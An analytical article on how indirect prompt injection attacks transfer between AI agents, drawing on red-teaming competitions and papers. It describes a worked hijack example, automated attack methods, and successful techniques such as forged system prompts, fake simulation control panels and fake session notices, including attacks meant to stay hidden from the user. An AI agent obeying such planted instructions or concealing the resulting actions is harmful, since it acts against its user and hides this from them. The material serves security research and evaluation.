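# Transfer of prompt injection attacks between AI agents: models, scaffolds and tasks

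## What does it mean for an attack on an AI agent to transfer?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools, for example to read email, browse the web, run code or operate a computer. The software around the model is called the scaffold. It holds the system prompt, tool definitions, message format, memory and any filters, and it runs the loop that feeds tool results back to the model. Agents read a lot of material written by strangers, who can plant instructions in it to make an agent act against its user's wishes. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. Such an attack transfers when it was developed against one agent and also works against another, which may have a different model, scaffold or task.

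Transfer matters to attackers because they often cannot experiment on the agent they want to hijack, so they have to practise on something similar. It matters to testers because they have large collections of attacks that broke earlier models and want to know what running those attacks against a new model would prove. Both groups need to be clear about exactly what carried over.

### How an injection hijacks an agent

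In a hypothetical case, Nadia asks her email assistant which of today's messages need a reply. The scaffold combines the system prompt, the list of tools (one fetches mail, another creates calendar entries) and Nadia's request into one text. The model receives this text and outputs a call to the mail tool. The scaffold runs the call, appends the five returned messages to the text, and passes it all back to the model. Normally, the model then answers Nadia's question.

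One of the five messages is a newsletter from a garden centre. Its author has added a paragraph aimed at AI assistants, disguised as a notice from the calendar service, with a request to add the entry "Water the ferns" on Friday. The body of the newsletter is the injection point, the place where the attacker can write. If the model's next output is a call to the calendar tool with that title and Friday's date, the scaffold runs it like any other call. The attack has then succeeded, and Nadia has a calendar entry she didn't ask for. The same steps would move money if the tool were for payments instead.

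Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, attribute a model's compliance with injected instructions to the format of its input. The model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), in which only textual markers separate the system prompt, the user's request and a tool's output. The same attention mechanism processes the newsletter and Nadia's question. Developers train models to resist instructions that arrive in tool results, with uneven success.

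In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and wants the model to produce prohibited content. The attack has mostly succeeded once the model becomes generally compliant. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) stresses that an injection must also make the model emit one particular tool call with the right parameters. If Nadia's assistant books the ferns for Thursday, or writes that it has noted the ferns without calling the tool, the garden centre has failed. More can therefore go wrong when an injection moves to a new target.

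### Where the attacks come from

Much of the large-scale evidence comes from human attackers. In public competitions such as the one reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), participants write injections against anonymised models for prize money, read how the agent responds, and revise. A small number of skilled participants account for a large part of the successes.

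Gradient search requires a model's weights, so it is run on open-weight models, whose weights are public. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), places filler tokens around the attacker's request. It then repeatedly uses the model's gradients to find token substitutions that make a compliant reply more likely, and keeps the best one each time. The resulting text is mostly gibberish.

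An attacker can use a language model to search for injections with access only to the target's responses. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one model writes candidate injections, a second model scores the target's responses, and the algorithm drops weak candidates and refines promising ones. The resulting injections read like plausible notices or memos.

The newest approach trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. In *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a small language model writes a batch of injections for a test case. Each injection gets a reward of one if the agent carries out the attacker's task and zero if it does not, and the model's weights are adjusted toward the injections that succeeded. If every injection in a batch fails, the attacker learns nothing, so training is hard to start against robust targets. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against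 prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses reinforcement learning in-house to automate red teaming of a browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-Red, an attacker that trains at the same time as the defender models it attacks.

### What carries over, and to where

The simplest thing to transfer is an exact text, such as the garden centre's paragraph. An attacker can also reuse something somewhat looser, either a template, which keeps the wording but has a slot for the attacker's goal, or a technique, such as posing as a notice from the user's own software. A model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks can also be reused, and it can write a new paragraph for every new email.

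The target of a transferred attack may differ in its model, scaffold or task. "Task" covers both what Nadia asks for and what the garden centre wants. An attack text reused word for word has a fixed goal, so across tasks it can only carry over to other requests from Nadia. A new goal needs at least a template. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction. In what they call fixed-injection transfer, the attacker's goal stays the same and the user's task varies. In cross-task transfer, the attacker reuses a learned suffix, or the attacker model that writes suffixes, in entirely new contexts.

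That makes nine combinations, and each is a separate claim about Nadia's assistant.

| What carries over | To another model | To another scaffold | To another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact text | The same paragraph produces the ferns entry after Nadia's provider swaps the model | The same paragraph works after the provider rewrites the system prompt and renames the calendar tool | The same paragraph works when Nadia asks for a list of invoices instead |
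| A template or technique | A notice posing as the calendar service, reworded for the new model, works | The same kind of notice works once it mentions the new tool names | The template works with a different goal in the slot, such as archiving a message |
| A trained attacker | The attacker trained against the old model writes paragraphs that hijack the new one | It writes paragraphs that work in a scaffold absent from its training | It writes paragraphs that work for requests and goals absent from its training |

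A result for one cell is weak evidence about its neighbours. If the provider swaps the model and the stored paragraph stops working, that settles the top left cell only for that paragraph, and the attacker model that wrote it may produce another working one within a minute. If the trained attacker does well against the new model, it may have done so with paragraphs that look nothing like the old ones, in which case no text has transferred.

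The middle row is the hardest to interpret because when a person rewords a notice for a new model, the result partly reflects that person's skill. Dziemian and colleagues describe a similar problem in their own data. Participants could see a strategy work on one model and adapt it for others, which may make transfer look more common than it is.

Switching between real products also tends to change several things at once. If Nadia moves to a rival assistant, she gets a different model, scaffold and set of tools. If an attack then fails, the failure alone doesn't show which change stopped it.

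"Universal", like "transfer", has more than one meaning. Hofer and colleagues use "task-universal" for an injection that an algorithm optimised over many tasks on one model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the report on an earlier public competition, uses "universal" for attacks that stay effective across several scenarios and several models with minimal edits. An attack can easily meet one definition without meeting the other.

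### The transfer rate

For exact texts the measurement is simple. Collect the attacks that succeeded on a source model *s*, run them unchanged against a target model *t*, and count:

T(s,t) = (attacks from *s* that succeed on *t*) / (all attacks sourced from *s*)

A table of these rates, with sources as rows and targets as columns, is called a transfer matrix. It need not be symmetric, since attacks from *s* may often succeed on *t* while attacks from *t* rarely succeed on *s*. Some papers count tasks instead of attacks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) defines transferability as the share of tasks hijacked on the source that are also hijacked on the target, so ten different attacks on one task would count no more than a single attack.

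The diagonal of the matrix, T(s,s), gives the success rates of attacks rerun on the model they came from. These rates are well below 100%, even though every attack was collected because it had succeeded on that model. Models sample their output with some randomness, so the same newsletter can produce the ferns entry in one run and a clean answer in the next. Using another language model to simulate the tools or judge the outcome adds more noise. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, reruns on Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time.

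The way attacks enter a collection makes this worse. Suppose half of all candidate attacks work 90% of the time and the other half work 10% of the time. If each gets one try and the successes enter the collection, 90% of the entries are strong attacks, and a rerun succeeds 82% of the time. If each gets ten tries and enters the collection if any try works, nearly all the strong attacks get in, but so do about 65% of the weak ones. The rerun rate then drops to 58%, even though the candidate attacks and the model are the same. Competition participants can try an attack repeatedly before they submit it for judging, so their collections will tend toward the second case.

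A raw transfer rate therefore mixes up how well an attack carries over with how reliable it was to begin with. Dividing by the diagonal separates the two and gives the retained share:

retained share = T(s,t) / T(s,s)

Hofer and colleagues used GCG to find injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and then replayed them on the larger Qwen3-32B. Some were single-task injections, optimised for one known user request, and the others were task-universal.

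| Injections found by GCG | On Qwen3-4B, T(s,s) | On Qwen3-32B, T(s,t) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 61.3% | 24.7% | 24.7 / 61.3 = 40% |
| Task-universal | 47.5% | 36.0% | 36.0 / 47.5 = 76% |

The single-task injections are more effective than the task-universal ones on the source model. When transferred to the larger model, they lose well over half their effectiveness, while the task-universal injections keep three quarters of theirs and are then more effective.

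The retained share can exceed 100% when the target is easier to hijack than the source, and it is unstable when the success rate on the source is small. It also hides how often the attack works. An injection that succeeds 2% of the time on both source and target has a retained share of 100% but would be of little concern. The retained share is best read alongside the two success rates used to calculate it.

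### What moves the figure when the models stay the same

Selecting which attacks to test has the largest easily visible effect on reported success rates. Across all 80 of their test cases, the single-task GCG injections of Hofer and colleagues succeeded on Qwen3-4B in 23.0% of runs. The 61.3% above comes from a subset of 20 cases, for which they kept only injections that had worked at least once on the source. The same selection raised the rate for task-universal injections from 24.1% to 47.5%. This selection is sensible, since an injection that never worked has nothing to transfer, but the resulting transfer rate describes successful attacks and should not be read as the probability that a random attempt succeeds. Chen and colleagues likewise start their transfer experiments from the five source tasks with the highest success rates.

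Using the same runs to select attacks and measure their success also biases the comparison. Suppose an injection works 10% of the time, and a researcher runs it six times, keeps it only if it works at least once, and reports the success rate from those six runs. The expected reported rate for a kept injection is 21%. A diagonal computed this way is too high, so every retained share that uses it is too low. Running the selected attacks again on the source, and using only the new runs for the comparison, avoids this bias.

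When a researcher pools attacks that worked on different models, the average transfer rate depends on how many come from each model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, whose injections combine human persuasion principles with methods for manipulating language models, reports an average transferability of 82.5% for attacks that worked on GPT-5 and 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. A pool with equal parts of each would average about 61%. With nine attacks from DeepSeek-R1 for every one from GPT-5, the average would fall to about 43%, even though the models' robustness had not changed. The same problem may affect the competition data, because Dziemian and colleagues warn that attacks from less robust models dominate the set they used for their transfer tests.

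The reported success rate can also depend on the number of attempts. ASR@k counts a case as broken if any of *k* attempts succeeds, so it rises with every extra attempt, whereas averaging over more runs only makes a rate more precise. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one in ten succeeds 65% of the time. Studies also differ in what they count as an attempt. Hofer and colleagues run the same injection six times and average the results. Yin and colleagues have their trained attacker write ten different injections for each case on AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, one of OpenAI's models, 18.3% of the individual injections succeed, and at least one of the ten succeeds in 45.0% of the cases. If every injection had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 87%. The successes are evidently concentrated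 in certain cases, so the rate for ten attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one.

The method used to judge success can change the comparison between two models as well as the measured success rates. Hofer and colleagues worked in AgentDojo, a simulated office and banking environment that checks success by inspecting what changed, for example whether the calendar holds the new entry. They also used a language model as a judge to guide their searches, and compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's check. The judge missed no real successes, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported on Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29.4% on GPT-5. If they had relied on the judge for their results, it would have inflated the success rate about 1.9 times on Qwen3-4B and about 3.4 times on GPT-5. The retained share, GPT-5's rate divided by Qwen3-4B's, would have been almost 80% too high.

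Stricter definitions of success lower the measured success rate, again by different amounts for different models. Most scenarios in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues required the agent to perform the harmful action and to give no sign of it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those it also gave no sign of it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the corresponding share was only about a quarter. Under this definition, the ferns entry in Nadia's case would not count as a success if the assistant told her about it.

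Finally, a transfer figure depends on how much the attacker knew. A garden centre that mails thousands of subscribers does not know what Nadia will ask, or probably what her calendar tool is called. Dziemian and colleagues, by contrast, showed competition participants the whole conversation up to the injection point and told them the exact tool call to aim for, a setup the paper describes as more permissive than real conditions. The two kinds of GCG injection also differ in what the attacker knows. The single-task attacker knows the user's request and the state of the mailbox, while the task-universal attacker has only a sample of typical tasks.

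The replay on Qwen3-32B changed only the model, not the tasks, so mismatched task details don't explain why the single-task injections transferred less well. Hofer and colleagues suggest that searching over many tasks at once favours sturdier patterns, which a search on a single task can miss. That would explain the gap, but with one source model and 20 test cases it remains a guess.

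## How often did attacks from the large public competitions work on other models?

Most of the evidence on attacks written by people comes from two public competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The Agent Red Teaming challenge took place in March and April 2025, and the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena appeared in March 2026. After each competition, the organisers reran a sample of the successful attacks, unchanged, on a range of models. Success rates varied widely depending on which model an attack had originally broken and which model it was rerun on. In the second competition, attacks that had broken the most robust model worked at least 44% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had broken one of the weakest models almost never worked on the most robust one.

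### The 2025 challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the larger competition. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Each attempt was one session with an agent, and it succeeded if the agent broke a rule of its deployment. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. In one scenario, competitors had to make an AI medical clerk open another patient's records, and in another, make a calendar assistant delete all of a user's events for the year.

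Only the calendar scenario involves indirect injection. The medical clerk's attacker chats with it directly, as its user, which is closer to jailbreaking. The challenge included both kinds of attack. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct ones 5.7%. (These rates must use a different base from the overall totals, which give a rate of about 3.4%, lower than either.) The transfer results pool the two kinds, so they are not purely about injections like the one in Nadia's newsletter.

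Gray Swan (2025) published attack success rates for each model, from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these rates are out of date. The pattern of transfer is still useful because it can be tested against results from the later competition.

To build the replay set, the organisers first filtered the successes with a stricter judge, also a language model. Some filtering was necessary. In one scenario, competitors had to make the agent write in French, which it was forbidden to do, and one got credit for making it repeat "week-end" 100 times. The organisers then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave them 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so nearly every combination supplied its full five and no source model dominates the set. They reran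 the attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, the two that had not been in the contest.

For each replay, the organisers cut off a recorded conversation after the attacker's last contribution, let the target model continue, executed its tool calls, and stopped when the model made no more. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero where they could. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the results.

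This procedure may overstate transfer rates for multi-turn attacks. The target receives a transcript containing the source model's earlier replies, as if the target had written them. If the source model had partly agreed to something, the target starts from that position, whereas a real attacker would first have to bring the target to that point.

In the replays, attacks that had broken robust models transferred best, and those that had broken o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the most successful on other models. Weak models such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were vulnerable to attacks from nearly every source model. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the challenge, Zou (2025) put the transfer rate at 15 to 50%, depending on the model.

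### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second competition tested only indirect injection. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. As before, each attempt was one chat. The agents used tools such as email and smart-home controls, wrote code, or operated a computer.

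Most scenarios required the attack to stay hidden from the user, so a program checked the agent's action and a language model judged whether its visible reply revealed the attack. The organisers asked vendors to turn off any filters they place in front of their models, and left extended reasoning off by default. The models tested therefore had less protection than many products have.

For the replay, the organisers took up to nine distinct successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once against 15 models: the 13 from the contest, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. Four of the 15 cannot read images, so the organisers left out the computer-use scenarios for them and ran the remaining 2,449 attacks. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

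| Target model | In the contest? | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Yes | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Yes | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 45% |
| Kimi K2 | No | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than the contest's own, which ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model. The ranking also differs slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to break in the contest, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier were easier to break in the replay. Much of Gemini's high attack success rate in the contest came from computer-use scenarios, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded.

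When the organisers tested the attacks on each model, they included those that had originally broken that model. This makes little difference to the success rate for most models. For example, 344 of the attacks had originally broken Gemini 2.5 Pro, and if half of those work again, removing them lowers its rate only from 45% to about 44%. The effect is larger for Opus 4.5, whose 2.5% rate is about 67 successes. Attacks on Claude models worked again at least half the time, so at least 22 of the 67 must come from the 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus 4.5. Without those 44, attacks that had originally broken other models worked on Opus 4.5 at most 1.7% of the time.

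The pooled rates also reflect the mix of attacks, most of which come from weak source models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two Nova models, Qwen3 VL and DeepSeek V3.1 together account for 54% of the set, and Opus 4.5 for less than 2%, so the 2.5% rate for Opus 4.5 would be a poor estimate of its rate under a different mix.

The concealment requirement also lowers the rates, so the harmful actions themselves must have transferred at least as often as the table shows, and probably more often.

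### From strong models to weak ones

A few rows of the full transfer matrix are enough to show the pattern.

| Attacks that had broken | Number of attacks | Success on other targets | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44 to 81% | At least 50%, as reruns |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Up to 69% | At least 12% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | Over 10% on each | 1 to 5% |
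| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 to 64% on more vulnerable models | 0% |

Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 (first row) had a good chance of working on any other model in the set. Those that broke Qwen3 VL (last row) worked well on other vulnerable models but rarely worked on the two strongest Claude models.

CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the data, draws the same conclusion in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It says attacks developed against robust models are particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". Dziemian goes further, suggesting that someone who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything.

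### How well does the asymmetry hold up?

Some asymmetry would appear even if all the attacks were equally good, since almost any attack does better on Qwen3 VL than on Opus 4.5. Comparing success rates on a single target shows whether the attacks themselves differ. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least 44% of the attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with about 1% of those from Qwen3 VL. On weak targets the gap is much smaller, and the two ranges overlap.

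Sampling error can't explain it either. With 44 attacks, a rate of 44% has a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 59%, and a rate of 81% has one of about 67 to 90%. No whole number of successes out of 44 rounds to either 44% or 81%, so those two figures must come from fewer runs, perhaps on targets that skipped the computer-use attacks, and the true intervals are somewhat wider. The 0% for attacks from Qwen3 VL comes from 276 runs. Even if one attack had worked and been rounded down to 0%, the upper end of the interval would be about 2%.

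The 44 attacks are not independent, though. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results (the other four belonged to a pilot round), an average of three or four attacks per broken scenario. The 50 most active participants also accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the same people probably wrote many of the attacks. If attacks on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample is closer to 13 than to 44, and the interval around 44% widens to roughly 22 to 69%, which is still far above 2%.

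The choice of scenarios is a bigger problem. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and those 13 are probably easier than average to attack on any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37, so its attacks come from both easy and hard scenarios. The attacks from Opus 4.5 may succeed often on other models partly because they come from easier scenarios, which would inflate the 44 to 81%.

It would not explain why the Qwen3 VL attacks failed on Opus 4.5. If those attacks are spread evenly over the scenarios, about 97 of the 276 are in the 13 scenarios where someone broke Opus 4.5, and at most one of those 97 worked. The cleanest test would compare attacks from different source models within the same scenarios.

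Participants' reuse of attacks across models is harder to correct for. In the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan counted a break once for each combination of participant, model and scenario. Repeating a success on the same model earned nothing, so the obvious way to gain points was to paste an attack that had just worked into the next model. Five people tied at 924 breaks each and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 22 × 42 (and also 21 × 44), they had presumably broken every combination of model and scenario on offer. Gray Swan forbids participants to share attacks before it has awarded the prizes, so they were probably mostly reusing their own.

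Such reuse can produce the asymmetry by itself. Suppose a competitor writes an attack against a weak model, tries it on ten others, and finds that it works on several of them, including the most robust one. The attack can then enter the collection as one that broke the robust model, and it will have a high transfer rate because it was already known to work on several others. Attacks that failed on the robust model are recorded only under weaker models, and they will fail on it again when transfer is tested.

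The results for o3 in the 2025 challenge may be an example. Gray Swan added o3 towards the end, and it received about 14,000 chats, while most other models received more than 70,000. Attacks on o3 succeeded 2.50% of the time, only the sixth-lowest rate, yet the successful ones were among the most transferable. By then, participants could draw on weeks of attacks that had already worked on other models. Alternatively, this preparation may have raised the success rate, in which case o3 was more robust than 2.50% suggests.

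The direction of the asymmetry still holds despite these problems. It appears in two competitions with different models, and in the first, each source model supplied a similar number of attacks, so the result doesn't depend on one model with only a few. The 44 to 81% range is much less reliable. It fairly describes the 44 particular attacks behind it, but it is a poor estimate of how often a new attack developed from scratch on a robust model would work on other models.

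CAISI's "not the other way around" is right about Opus 4.5 but too strong as a general rule. Attacks from GPT-5 worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than 10% of the time, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the more robust of the two in the replay. The claim about cracking everything also needs qualifying, because more than half of the attacks from Opus 4.5 failed on the model where they worked least often. An attacker with all 44 probably has one that works on any given model, but a single attack may well fail.

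The idea that models in the same family share weaknesses has the least support. Two models from the same developer often have similar robustness, so a high transfer rate between them could just mean that the source's attacks work well on most models, or that the target is vulnerable to most attacks. A proper test would compare that rate with the rate expected from the source's general attack success and the target's general vulnerability.

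The second competition only partly supports the idea that attacks work better on models from the same family. Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5. Attacks from Claude Haiku 4.5 did not exceed 10%, even though Haiku belongs to the same family and had a similar success rate in the contest (1.3%, against 1.0% for Sonnet).

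### Models that were not in the contests

If a model was not in the contest, none of the collected attacks came from attempts against it, so every success in a replay is a transfer from another model. This matters considerably for the 2025 replay, because the set holds about 107 attacks per scenario, and usually five of them had already succeeded against the model being tested. With a single attack per scenario, the tested models broke their rules in 20 to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most of them did so in nearly all. But ten attacks drawn at random would include at least one of those five about 39% of the time, and 100 attacks almost certainly would.

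The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini don't have this problem. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the attacks worked well on both. Older models from Google and OpenAI had been in the contest, so these two were new but related to the source models.

In the second competition, the replayed attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding the attacks originally made against Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changes the gap, as the calculation above shows. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resists this collection of attacks much better. The replay doesn't show how well it would resist people who could study its responses and revise their attacks, since nobody in the contest had tried this on Gemini 3 Pro.

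The Kimi K2 comparison is less clear. The version without extended reasoning was vulnerable to 35% of the attacks and the reasoning version to 30%, even though the collection included 211 attacks that had already succeeded against the reasoning version. Reasoning may well have helped, but a single pair of models is weak evidence.

Stored attacks have continued to work on later models, though less and less often on the strongest ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark, most likely the 2025 set. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Success rates against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

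Anthropic has since moved to a newer benchmark, because Claude models had become so resistant to the 2025 set that it could no longer be used to tell them apart. Anthropic developed the new benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, it contains 1,130 attacks, chosen for their broad applicability, across 28 scenarios for coding, tool use and computer use.

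*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in July 2026. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 2.0% of cases on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models ranged from 20.0% for Sol to 43.9% for Luna.

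If the benchmark works as its description suggests, these results measure transfer to models newer than the attacks. Even so, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in more than two fifths of cases on GPT-5.6 Luna. The published rates don't separate the attacks by source model, so they can't confirm or refute the asymmetry.

Developers are also harder to compare because they had access to different attacks for training. After the Arena, according to Dziemian, Gray Swan gave each frontier lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models to train defences with, but held back part of the data to keep future evaluations valid. Anthropic, but not OpenAI, was therefore entitled to the attacks that had broken Claude models, which include the ones that transfer best. If Anthropic trained on them, part of its lead on this kind of benchmark may come from having trained on similar attacks.

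A second round of the Arena would help because it would produce new attacks and a new matrix. In March 2026, Dziemian announced quarterly updates, but Gray Swan's *Latest News* page, with posts up to August 2026, has no results from a later round.

### What it means that people found these attacks

Gray Swan prohibits automated tools in its competitions, so participants had to craft and submit every attack by hand, though they got some help from language models. In an interview that Gray Swan published, one competitor described a 4,225-word attack built on a fake system prompt that Claude had written on request. A person still decided what to ask for and which version to submit.

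The competitions therefore show that some texts work on many models without any changes. An automated attacker that writes ordinary language could in principle find similar texts, but it might not. The scoring in 2025 gave competitors a reason to look for attacks that work on many models, and they had weeks to learn which ones do. An algorithm that searches for attacks on a single model gets no reward for transfer, and it may find a text that exploits some peculiarity of that model.

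The failures are also hard to generalise from. A competitor attacking Qwen3 VL could stop at the first attack that worked, which might be crude because the model is so weak. The failure of these attacks on Opus 4.5 is therefore weak evidence about whether a search algorithm could use Qwen3 VL to find attacks that do work on Opus 4.5. The algorithm could keep searching after its first success, or search on several open-weight models at once and keep only the attacks that work on all of them.

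## How much of a large attack collection is universal, and how much fits one target?

Few of the texts in the competition collections work across many scenarios, but the techniques behind them turn up almost everywhere. The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena found five clusters of near-identical attacks in its collection that each worked in three or more scenarios. Those clusters hold 117 texts, which is 1.4% or 4.4% of the successes, depending on which version of the collection the organisers searched. The technique of forging system prompts, however, succeeded against every model and in every scenario in the 2025 challenge. Machine-written attacks are harder to judge, because an automated attacker that finds a working trick tends to use it everywhere.

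### How the organisers searched

Both competition papers look for universal attacks in much the same way. A sentence encoder (a small language model) converts each successful attack text into a list of 768 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The organisers then calculate the cosine similarity of pairs of texts, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. They link texts whose similarity is above a threshold, and texts connected by a chain of links form a cluster. They keep the clusters that span enough scenarios.

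| | 2025 challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Which texts can link | Single-turn attacks on different scenarios, if one is among the other's 100 nearest neighbours | Any two successful attacks |
| Minimum spread | 5 scenarios and 2 models | 3 scenarios |

The rules for the 2025 challenge were stricter, so the two sets of results don't show a trend.

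This method finds reused wording but can miss reused ideas. Suppose one attacker hijacks Nadia's assistant with a terse error message from the calendar service, and another uses a chatty product announcement from the same service. The idea is the same, but the texts share few words, so their similarity may well fall below the threshold. Two injections about dental appointments could score higher even if they use different tricks, because ordinary sentence encoders respond largely to topic. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, clustered attack templates and compared the clusters with labels for how the templates were built. Agreement was about halfway between chance and a perfect match when the encoder was instructed to represent how a text is built and not what it asks for. It was clearly lower without that instruction.

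The method also overcounts, because someone who changes two words of a working attack and submits it in the next scenario adds another member to the cluster without discovering anything new. Chains of links can also put dissimilar texts in the same cluster. At a threshold of 0.8, if A links to B and B links to C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.28. That doesn't seem to have mattered much in the Arena data, since the average similarity within each cluster was at least 0.83.

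### Five clusters, mostly from four people

These are the clusters that Dziemian and colleagues found.

| What the texts do | Texts | Scenarios | Models | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present the conversation as a simulation with a control panel | 63 | 21 of 41 | 9 | 1 |
| Imitate a formal document that voids the usual rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Set out "high-priority" rules with lines and emojis | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
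| Assign the agent an invented mode for interpreting its rules | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Open with harmless material, such as a job application, then give commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Dziemian and colleagues describe the set they searched both as all successful attacks, which would be 8,648 texts, and as the entire benchmark, which would be the 2,679 texts they sampled for replay. The 117 texts are 1.4% of the 8,648 or 4.4% of the 2,679.

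The broadly transferable templates probably had many more copies in the full collection, most of which the sample's cap of nine per model and scenario left out. According to the paper, successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered these templates. But the sample's 117 texts over 13 models average only nine per model, which would hardly be visible on a graph when the average model had about 665 successes. If the cap did leave out most copies, the templates' share of all 8,648 successes is unknown and could be well above 1.4%.

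One participant wrote all 63 texts in the largest cluster, and three others wrote one cluster each, so four of the 464 participants account for 98 of the 117 texts. The largest cluster therefore represents a single discovery, and its size mostly reflects how often its author reused it. The simulation template is still dangerous, since one person used it to break more than half of the scenarios. But its 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models, so there may be no single model on which it works in all 21 scenarios.

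The fifth cluster has nine authors, but it may not be a single template. An encoder that responds to topic could group texts about job applications even if they go on to use different tricks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes most of the attacks in the 2025 challenge as highly tailored to one scenario and one model, but gives no figure. One template with a slot for the attacker's request led to violations in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. These rates are more informative than the size of a cluster because they also count the scenarios where the template failed. But the paper gives no such rate for a Claude or OpenAI model, so the template may be universal across tasks only on weaker models.

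### Attacks outside the clusters

An attack can fit a single scenario and still work on many models. One scenario in the Arena asks participants to make a shopping agent post a one-star review. The winning text is useless against a smart-home agent, so it can't join a cluster unless its author rewrites it for other scenarios. But it may work on ten models in the shopping scenario. The small size of the clusters is therefore weak evidence that attacks fit only one model, and the transfer rates from both competitions show that many attacks work on more than one.

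The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released give a better estimate. These attacks had broken Qwen3 VL but did not transfer to any closed model. The replay set has 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL, so at least a third of them failed on all ten closed models. If the release includes every such attack, the other two thirds worked on at least one closed model. Each attack had only one try per model, so some of the 95 might succeed on a second attempt. Some may also already work on other open-weight models.

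Qwen3 VL is one of the weakest models in the set, and attacks on stronger models transfer better, so a third is probably too high for the whole collection.

### Techniques spread further than texts

Variants of the forged system prompt broke all 22 models and all 44 scenarios in the 2025 challenge. Participants also broke Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models there, with text that imitated the model's reasoning and with fake notices that a new session had begun.

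Dziemian and colleagues tried to measure techniques more systematically. A language model wrote more than 150,000 descriptions of strategies, covering every submission. The organisers sorted these into nearly 1,000 groups, then used another model and their own judgement to reduce them to 27 strategies. They labelled every attempt with the strategies it used, about four on average.

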